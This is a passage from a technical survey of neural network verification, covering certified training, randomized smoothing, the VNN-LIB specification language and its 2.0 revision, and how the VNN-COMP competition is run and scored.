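Bound propagation often proves a property for part of the input region, and earlier verifiers made no use of this. In the worked example, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 already proves y ≤ 2.5 for every input with x1 ≤ 0.5. Only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 still need checking. On this smaller region both neurons have inputs in [−0.5, 2], the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

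y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8

which is at most 2.4. This proves the claim without splitting a single neuron.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, built this idea into α,β-CROWN for the 2025 competition. They also clip with the conditions from neuron splits, which bound propagation can translate into inequalities on the inputs. "Relaxed clipping" uses a simple formula to shrink the input box around the region that remains. "Complete clipping" uses the inequalities to tighten the bounds of selected neurons directly, which requires solving a small optimisation problem for each neuron. Their GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten steps.

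Reducing the number of cases does not always save time. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the total time by only 27%. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on both benchmarks.

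Clipping helped most on hard control problems. For one quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish within three days. Relaxed clipping completed the proof in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a version with a larger operating region, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours.

Zhou and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on their own hardware. These are the numbers of instances proved on three image benchmarks:

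| Method | oval22 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 119 | 135 |
| BICCOS | 25 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 29 | 168 | 157 |

BICCOS gained less over β-CROWN on the two large benchmarks here than in its own paper, while clipping improved both methods on all three benchmarks. On the CIFAR-100 networks, even the best combination left up to 37 instances unproven that may well be true.

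## Certified training and the machine learning side of the field

The verifiers in the previous three sections try to answer a query about a trained network. Many machine learning researchers instead change the network, or add a second procedure around it, so that they can guarantee robustness with little computation. They publish mainly at machine learning conferences and measure success differently.

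VNN-COMP gives a verifier equal credit for a proof and a counterexample. Papers on certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove, report certified accuracy instead. This measure counts both counterexamples and timeouts against the network, so it depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, for example, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) treated every image their solver could not settle as if it had an adversarial example.

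Machine learning papers also use different vocabulary. They often call a complete method "exact" and an incomplete one "conservative", and some report "verified error", which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. Cordeiro and colleagues define "robustness" as a limit on how far the outputs may move, while training papers usually require only that the correct class keep the highest score, so a network can meet one definition and fail the other.

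### Training against the worst case

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. To make a network robust, researchers would like to reduce the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so they use an underestimate or an overestimate instead.

Adversarial training uses a low estimate of the worst-case loss. At each step, an attack searches for a harmful change to an image, and the network learns from the altered image. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are very hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of the images, with changes of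 up to 2/255 per pixel. Yet the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

An attack can miss an error. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 attack steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

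Certified training uses an overestimate of the worst-case loss, computed by an incomplete verifier, so if the estimate is low, the true worst-case loss must be low too. Two groups published early versions in 2018. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter started from the linear relaxation of the network. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, in which any permitted solution gives a valid bound, though not necessarily the best one. Wong and Kolter could therefore fix a dual solution in advance instead of solving a linear program at every training step. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming to derive a penalty for the loss. Gowal and colleagues argued that such methods were hard to scale to larger networks.

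### Interval bound propagation

Their own method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses the interval arithmetic from the first section. Each layer's box has a centre μ and a half-width r for every neuron. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to the lower and upper limits separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

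From the final limits, IBP builds the least favourable set of scores, ẑ, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The training loss is

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here z contains the ordinary scores, y is the correct class, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. Training starts with κ = 1, which gives ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ, typically to 1/2, while the permitted change to the image grows from zero. Training was unstable without this gradual start.

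Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.78% to 32.04% for changes of up to 8/255, and on handwritten digits from 80.68% to 91.95% for changes of up to 0.3. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached only 6.13% for changes of up to 1/255, although guessing would give 0.1%.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds of the methods covered so far, so its success was a surprise. It works partly because training can change the network until the bounds become tight.

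In the worked example, suppose the weight on x2 is w instead of 1, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2). Interval arithmetic then bounds y by 2 + 2w. With w = 1 the bound is 4, but with w = 0.25 it is 2.5, which is enough to prove the claim. The true maximum is 2 in both cases. However, the network with the smaller weight responds less to x2. When x1 = 0, its output is a quarter of what it was with w = 1, and this reduces accuracy if x2 carries useful information.

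Tighter relaxations also make the loss harder to minimise. Jovanović and colleagues, cited by Melis and colleagues, found that these relaxations make the loss discontinuous, so it can jump when the weights change slightly.

Tighter bounds sometimes work better, though. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned CROWN-IBP and plain IBP on CIFAR-10. For changes of up to 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% and IBP 55.99%. For changes of up to 8/255, IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%. In that setting, CROWN-IBP worked best when the linear bounds were almost entirely phased out by the end of training.

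### Combining attacks and bounds

Networks trained only on interval bounds lose a lot of standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images they classify correctly. Most current methods therefore combine the low and high estimates. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced, simply takes a weighted average:

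L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP

This α is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. The method is adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP training at α = 1. In between, the loss may be lower than the true worst case, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to prove it after training. SABR, another combined method, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the altered image that the attack found.

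De Palma and colleagues found that the best α is not necessarily the one that brings the loss closest to the true worst case. The best value also depends on the verifier, because a weaker verifier needs a network that is easier to verify. Melis and colleagues tested values between 0.0005 and 0.05 with their own combined method. Lowering α increased standard accuracy throughout, but certified accuracy rose only at first and then fell sharply.

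Complete verification with branch and bound can raise certified accuracy substantially, and it helps most when the permitted changes to the input are small. For one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 51.35%, the figure from linear bounds alone, to 63.24%. At 8/255, the corresponding network gained less than one percentage point.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, adds an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities the teacher gives the original, while an IBP term keeps the student verifiable. With the hard-to-verify teacher described above, the student reached a certified accuracy of 65.08%. Its standard accuracy was 79.21%, compared with the teacher's 88.67%.

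### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed a set of such networks to VNN-COMP 2026. All six are convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and Ladner and colleagues report the results:

| Dataset and largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
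|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these alone took more than 800 hours.

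The timeouts make it impossible to say which of the first two networks is more robust. If every unsettled property were true, the normal network would be robust on 72.62% of the images and the wide one on 74.61%. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier.

For the competition, Kaulen selected ten queries per network: two that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer, and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration had therefore failed to solve 18 of the 60 instances. The time limits add up to six hours, an average of six minutes per instance.

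### The best results and how far to trust them

These are the highest certified accuracies among the results in the 2025 and 2026 papers and reports considered here:

| Dataset and largest change | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, in the 2026 benchmark | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
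| CIFAR-10, 8/255, any network | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |

SortNet, an earlier method, replaces ReLU with a specialised architecture. It does well at 8/255 but is behind the leading ReLU methods in the other two settings.

For ReLU networks at a perturbation size of 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than four percentage points since Gowal and colleagues reported 32.04% in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this size has stalled. They compared four methods by their Pareto fronts, the networks that no other network beats on standard or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. At 8/255 all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed to the combined front. Some progress reported elsewhere may have come from comparing well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.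 After retuning, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 was almost nine points higher than in an earlier benchmark, and its certified accuracy nearly four points higher.

Researchers in this area commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments so that their figures would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results were almost always worse. Their record result on Tiny ImageNet therefore probably somewhat overestimates performance on new images.

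### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives up on proving anything about the original network f. Instead, it defines a new classifier g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how robust g is. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, f returns the most common class with probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. Then g's decision cannot change within a distance of

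R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, with σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, and 1.16 when p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01.

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. With two classes, this classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. After a change of length d, it still returns the original class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than R. No larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f.

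The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and standard accuracy fell to 44% because the larger radius needed more noise.

These radii use a different distance measure from the certified training results above. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of 1/255 to every value at once.

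The guarantee is also probabilistic. Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates bounds on them from random samples. The user sets in advance the small chance that these bounds are wrong and the certificate is invalid. Sampling also takes time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network.

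VNN-COMP tools and smoothing solve different problems, so they do not compete. A competition instance requires a proof or a counterexample for the original network f, and a certificate for the smoothed classifier g provides neither. Smoothing also doesn't help with most properties of a controller, such as the ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict". The competition's verifiers cannot exactly evaluate g, because it depends on an average over infinitely many noisy inputs.

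### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach limits how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes, which is called bounding its Lipschitz constant. If the correct class leads by m, and an input change of size d can reduce this lead by at most k·d, then no change smaller than m/k can alter the decision. Calculating this threshold takes only one run of the network.

*LipNeXt* (2026) extends such networks to billions of parameters and improves on earlier methods in nearly every comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, reports that adding artificially generated training images raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points. The gains shrink as the dataset grows, because each improvement of about five points requires doubling the data.

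### How far the two sides have merged

Certified training and bound propagation now share many people and tools. Kolter worked on one of the first certified training methods, on randomized smoothing, and on β-CROWN. Alessio Lomuscio, who co-chaired the 2019 Stanford symposium, co-authored the MTL-IBP paper. Kaulen helps run VNN-COMP and presented his training library, CTRAIN, at SAIV. His group uses α,β-CROWN to measure certified accuracy, as do Melis and colleagues. The CORA team works on both training and verification.

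Verification time limits both sides, and either faster verifiers or easier-to-verify networks can reduce it. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark is aimed at faster verifiers, while Kaulen and colleagues want training methods to produce networks that are quick to verify. They found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the Pareto fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

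Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks remain largely separate from work on general verifiers, because they produce their own certificates and do not need one. Certified training covers only a small part of what verifiers are used for. Most of its experiments concern local robustness on a few image datasets, while the competition also includes controllers, power systems and databases.

For these other properties, training and verification are still poorly connected. Cordeiro and colleagues describe them as two parallel pipelines, each with its own version of the property. A developer may have to write the same requirement twice, as a training loss and as a specification, and no established method ensures that the two agree.

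## VNN-LIB and the traditions of SAT and SMT solving

The specifications in VNN-COMP are in VNN-LIB, a language that takes its notation from SMT solvers.

### What the older solver communities had built

SAT researchers exchange purely logical formulas in the DIMACS format, in which the clause "A or not B or C" becomes the line `1 -2 3 0`. They collected instances in a library called SATLIB and have held regular competitions since 2002. SMT researchers, whose formulas also contain arithmetic, share a language and library called SMT-LIB and have held a competition, SMT-COMP, since 2005. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, so every solver that follows the standard works on the same question.

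SV-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that verify software, began in 2012. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition covered 74 verifiers, with 36,402 tasks for C programs and 1,731 for Java programs. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. A correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly reported violation earns 1, while a wrong proof loses 32 points and a false alarm loses 16. In many categories a verifier must also supply a witness, which is evidence that a separate program uses to check the answer.

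There is little evidence that such contests make solvers faster. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023), Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues credit libraries such as SATLIB and SMT-LIB, and their competitions, with a substantial part in the progress of their fields. VNN-COMP's organisers have made the same argument about SMT-LIB. Neither group gives measurements, and solvers might have improved without any contest.

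The number of verifiers entered in SV-COMP by active teams grew from 10 in 2012 to 45 in 2026. *SV-COMP 2025* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that many papers use the competition's tasks in their experiments. Before the final evaluation in 2025, the organisers carried out 3.3 million test runs, which took 17 years of processor time. Developers who can see which tasks their tool fails probably improve it faster, but nobody can say by how much.

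VNN-COMP has adopted several of these practices. The organisers use common formats and publish the instances. The short tool papers are modelled on those of SV-COMP, where a jury with a representative of each tool reviews them. Both contests penalise wrong answers heavily. At SV-COMP, one wrong proof cancels the points from 16 correct ones, and at VNN-COMP, one wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones. But SV-COMP's tasks include the expected answer, while for most VNN-COMP instances nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

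### A query in VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB came from the universities of Genoa and Sassari. Two of its four designers, Armando Tacchella and Luca Pulina, had also written the 2010 paper that started the field. VNN-COMP has used the language since its second edition.

A query consists of two files. The first contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of operations and lets developers train it in one software framework and run it in another. The second contains the specification, written in a subset of SMT-LIB.

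Suppose the claim about the network in the worked example is that y stays below 2.5 whenever x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1]. Apart from variable declarations, the specification has five lines. X_0 and X_1 stand for the two inputs and Y_0 for the output. Each operator comes before the values it compares.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))` | x1 is at least −1 |
| `(assert (<= X_0 1.0))` | x1 is at most 1 |
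| `(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))` | x2 is at least −1 |
| `(assert (<= X_1 1.0))` | x2 is at most 1 |
| `(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))` | y is at least 2.5 |

The last line negates the claim because VNN-LIB has no way to write "for all inputs". A query only tests whether some values satisfy every assertion at once, so the user has to describe a counterexample.

Cordeiro and colleagues criticise the language for leaving this negation to the file's author, who must take some care over it. The third ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. A counterexample gives it the lowest score, so the file must compare it with each of the four other advisories, and all four comparisons must hold. Local robustness fails if any wrong class outscores the correct one, so the author must join those comparisons with `or`.

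The files can also get very long, because version 1.0 uses a separate variable for every input and output value. Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that a robustness specification for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes takes a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical definition fits on one line.

### Four defects

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four defects in version 1.0, starting with its lack of a formal syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and they ended up with incompatible variants of the language. In practice, the example parser that Stanley Bak wrote for VNN-COMP served as the definition. The developers of the Python package *vnnlib*, for instance, aim to cover whatever that parser could read.

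Experts disagree about which arithmetic VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic operations as 2.0, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express. Probably the specification permitted these constraints but many parsers did not accept them. The 2023 description of the language by Demarchi and colleagues also contains a contradiction. It lets authors number the entries of a table in "row-major order", which means row by row, but its formula numbers them column by column. In a table with two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the second entry of the first row is number 1 in row-major order but number 2 by the formula.

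Another defect is that a query covers only one network with one input and one output, although the input and output may each contain many numbers. Users cannot compare two networks or two runs of the same network, or set a condition on a hidden neuron.

Version 1.0 also has no number types, so users cannot specify whether the verifier should treat the network's values as exact real numbers or as floating-point numbers. This choice can change the answer.

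Finally, the language has no formal semantics, that is, no exact definition of the mathematical problem that a file stands for. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier or a program that generates queries handles the language correctly, and the same condition can be read in opposite ways. In a cruise-control example from the paper by Demarchi and colleagues, the network outputs a suggested acceleration that should lie between −3 and 1, and the output condition states these limits. In a VNN-COMP file, the same limits would describe a counterexample, so a verifier would return SAT as soon as it found an input with an acceptable acceleration.

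ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in image classifiers, in one sentence: the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output. Readers have to consult the documentation of software such as NumPy or PyTorch for details of other operators. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

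Software verification has a similar problem, because C and Java also lack a clear formal semantics. In 2026, SV-COMP's organisers added 254 trial tasks written in SV-LIB, a new format with a clear formal semantics.

### Changing the network to fit the language

Benchmark authors often got around the limits of VNN-LIB by building part of the property into the network. For example, the networks in the ml4acopf benchmark predict how to run a power grid. A usable prediction has to satisfy physical constraints, some of which contain sines and cosines, but VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The proposers therefore extended each network to calculate how much the prediction violates each constraint. The specification then only has to limit the size of the violation, but the verifier has to handle the sines and cosines as network operations.

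LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its proposers had approximated the controller with simple linear models and wanted to prove that the controller's output stays within a margin of the models' output. The permitted output therefore depends on the input. They added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the other layers to the output, and a linear layer that combines them with the controller's output. The claim y ≤ x1 + 2 in the worked example could be handled in the same way. The extended network would output y − x1, and the query would be whether this can exceed 2.

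The nn4sys benchmark contains networks for computer systems, including database indexes. Some database indexes use a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network instead.

Roy and colleagues object that when networks are merged, researchers verify a different file from the one that runs in the application. Merging also hides useful information, such as whether the file contains two copies of the same network. A verifier that does not detect the copies cannot reuse the bounds from one for the other.

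### Version 2.0

In July 2025, Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia invited comments on a draft of version 2.0 in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025). Two of his master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, wrote the draft with the original Italian team. Daggitt released the final version on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026.

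A query in 2.0 declares its networks before it makes any assertions. This allows properties that involve two runs of one network. An example is monotonicity: in the worked example, increasing x1 while x2 stays the same never lowers y. The counterexample query, without the line that gives the language version, is

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
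  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (> V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

Here f and g are the same network, with inputs X and V and outputs Y and W. The assertions describe a pair of inputs in which V has a larger first coordinate than X and the same second coordinate, but a lower output. The correct answer is UNSAT because neither neuron in the example decreases as x1 increases, so no such pair exists. A 1.0 file can't name the two runs separately, so a user would first have to merge two copies of the network.

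The line `(equal-to f)` marks a network as a copy of `f`, so the verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other. A similar line, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect large savings from this information but report no measurements.

A network can also have several outputs and several inputs, such as an image and data about it. With `declare-hidden`, the query's author can name a value inside the network and set conditions on it. The user links the declarations to ONNX files when starting the verifier, rather than in the query, so the query still works after a developer exports the network again with different internal names.

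Every input and output has a number type, such as `float32`, a common format for rounded numbers. The two sides of a comparison must have the same type. The type `real`, used in the example, allows the verifier to treat the network as a function over exact real numbers, so the result may not hold for the program that actually runs. Most existing verifiers could not take part without this option.

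Roy and colleagues also had to define the meaning of a query even though ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Their solution is the "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply. It includes the format's number types, a way to refer to the output of each operation, and the mathematical function each model computes. They define VNN-LIB entirely in terms of this list. Each version of ONNX can have its own network theory, so a new number type in ONNX does not require a new version of VNN-LIB.

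This makes the meaning of a query exact only if the meaning of the ONNX file is also exact, and someone still has to define what each ONNX operator computes. Roy and colleagues wrote their own definitions in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that the rules of the language are consistent with each other.

VNN-LIB 2.0 still has no "for all", so authors must describe a counterexample. It supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf still needs its extra layers. LinearizeNN no longer needs extra layers, because an assertion can now compare an output directly with a formula containing the inputs.

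### Adoption in 2026

In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) offered developers ready-made parsers and student help with upgrading their tools. In tests, the new parsers were between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

Seven months later, all 30 benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in 2.0. This overstates the change, because 26 of them also had a 1.0 version, which tools could use when they met something unfamiliar. The other four benchmarks, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, are a better test. Six of the 13 tools solved at least one of these instances:

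| Benchmark (50 instances each) | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | n2v | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0 | 39 | 19 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 38 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 50 |
| Smart Turn multimodal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every instance in the last two benchmarks has a counterexample, so these benchmarks tested whether tools could read the new queries and search for violations, but not whether the tools could prove such properties. NeuralSAT, fourth in the main ranking, entered none of the four benchmarks. Agate's developer wrote a new parser instead of using an official one, and at the time of the competition this parser could not read strict inequalities such as `<`.

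Ladner and colleagues want the 2027 competition to use only VNN-LIB 2.0. They also plan to adopt that version's standard commands for starting a verifier.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Even in VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification is a low-level list of conditions on individual numbers. Users can write requirements more naturally in the languages Vehicle and CAISAR, and a program then translates them into queries for a verifier. In both languages, a user can define robustness once and apply it to every image in a dataset.

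Daggitt is one of the developers of Vehicle, a functional programming language. Users can write "for all" in Vehicle, so they can state the property itself instead of its negation. Its types include the sizes of arrays, so the compiler can reject a specification that expects the wrong number of inputs before any verification starts. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, Vehicle generates the queries, runs a verifier such as Marabou, and uses the answers to determine whether the original property holds. It can also pass a proved property to Agda, where a user can include it in a proof about a larger system.

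This helps with what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. A requirement for a car might be stated in metres and kilometres per hour, while the network receives scaled numbers without units. A mistake in translating between the two can make a correct proof irrelevant to the car.

CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for verifying programs, and its developers include Augustin Lemesle of the PyRAT team. CAISAR works with many more verifiers than Vehicle and can combine several of them, but its types do not include array sizes. This comparison comes from Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages.

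CAISAR let users describe properties of several networks before VNN-LIB did, but at first it could not turn them into queries. For certain kinds of property, CAISAR 2.0 automates the benchmark authors' workaround by merging the networks and part of the specification into one ONNX file.

With VNN-LIB 2.0, such tools can pass several networks directly to a verifier, if it supports them. The standard therefore includes a command that makes a verifier list its capabilities. The maintainers of VNN-LIB collect these lists in a public database, where users can search for verifiers that support, for example, convolutions and polynomial arithmetic.

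## How VNN-COMP is run and scored

The VNN-COMP organisers run all the tools themselves on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The teams that enter tools help settle the rules and vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking.

### From the call to the results

Wooding sent out the call for the 2026 edition on 21 February, with these dates:

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
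| 24 March | Teams register their interest |
| 2 April | Rules meeting on Zoom |
| 1 May | Organisers finalise the rules |
| 8 May | Deadline for new benchmarks |
| 29 May | Tool teams vote on the benchmarks |
| 30 June | Deadline for tools, start of the final runs |
| 24–25 July | Results at SAIV in Lisbon |

Teams could still join after March, and nobody had to travel to Lisbon. Participants discussed the rules, the benchmarks and the tool submissions in three public threads on GitHub.

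The later dates slipped. According to Ladner and colleagues, participants were still proposing and discussing benchmarks in June, and the eleven teams submitted their tools by mid-July. That may have left the organisers little more than a week for the final runs. In 2025, according to the competition website, they had moved the vote from 2 to 19 June and the tool deadline from 30 June to 14 July.

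### Choosing the benchmarks

A benchmark proposer supplies the networks, the specifications and a script that generates instances from a random seed. The organisers can draw new instances for the final runs, so teams cannot prepare their tools for particular ones. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025, teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. Randomisation does not help with a benchmark such as ACAS Xu, which is a fixed list of 186 queries.

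Each tool team then fills in one ballot. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote enters the extended track. Each track has its own ranking. A benchmark with no votes would go unscored, but this did not happen in 2024 or 2026.

The regular track had 12 of the 20 benchmarks in 2024, 16 of 25 in 2025 and 24 of 30 in 2026. (One table in the 2026 report labels seven of those 24 as extended. The labels are probably left over from an earlier year, because the winner's regular-track score would have been impossible with fewer than 24 benchmarks.) The four benchmarks that existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0 were all in the extended track.

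Teams can propose benchmarks as well as vote on them, and they have a reason to vote for those that suit their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. However, a team needs votes from many of its competitors to get a benchmark into that track.

### Machines and time limits

A team submits three scripts, which install the tool, prepare an instance and run it. It also chooses one of three types of machine:

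| AWS machine | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

The three machines cost about the same per hour. A tool that cannot use a GPU gets more processors instead, so the competition compares what tools can do for the same money. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and switched to the g5 in 2026.

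The benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits can total at most six hours per benchmark. A benchmark could have six one-hour instances, for example, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The limit for ACAS Xu is 116 seconds per query, although one of these queries took Reluplex 50 hours in 2017.

Two benchmarks exceeded the limit in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 15 hours for LinearizeNN (15 minutes per instance) and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf (10 minutes per instance), and do not explain either total.

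The organisers restart each tool for every instance. Startup time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a new tool from the University of New South Wales. The organisers measure this overhead on trivial networks and adjust the time limits to account for it.

### From points to a ranking

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for each wrong one. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" scores 0. The organisers add up the points for each benchmark and scale them:

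benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the most points any tool earned)

The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so every benchmark has the same weight.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances. Tool A solves 90 and makes no errors, so it has 900 points. Tool B solves 95 but gets another wrong, so it has 950 − 150 = 800 points. If no other tool does better, A's benchmark score is 100 and B's is 88.9, even though B solved more instances.

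One wrong answer matters far more on a small benchmark. Cersyve, a set of queries about controllers, has only 12 instances, so a tool with 11 correct answers and one wrong one would get −40 points. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, a tool with one wrong answer and the rest correct would still score at least 98.5.

In the published scores, negative totals appear to count as zero. In 2026 Agate had 254 correct answers and 955 wrong ones, which would come to −140,710 points before scaling, but its final score was 0. Neither the written rules nor the description of the 2021 scoring script in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* covers negative totals.

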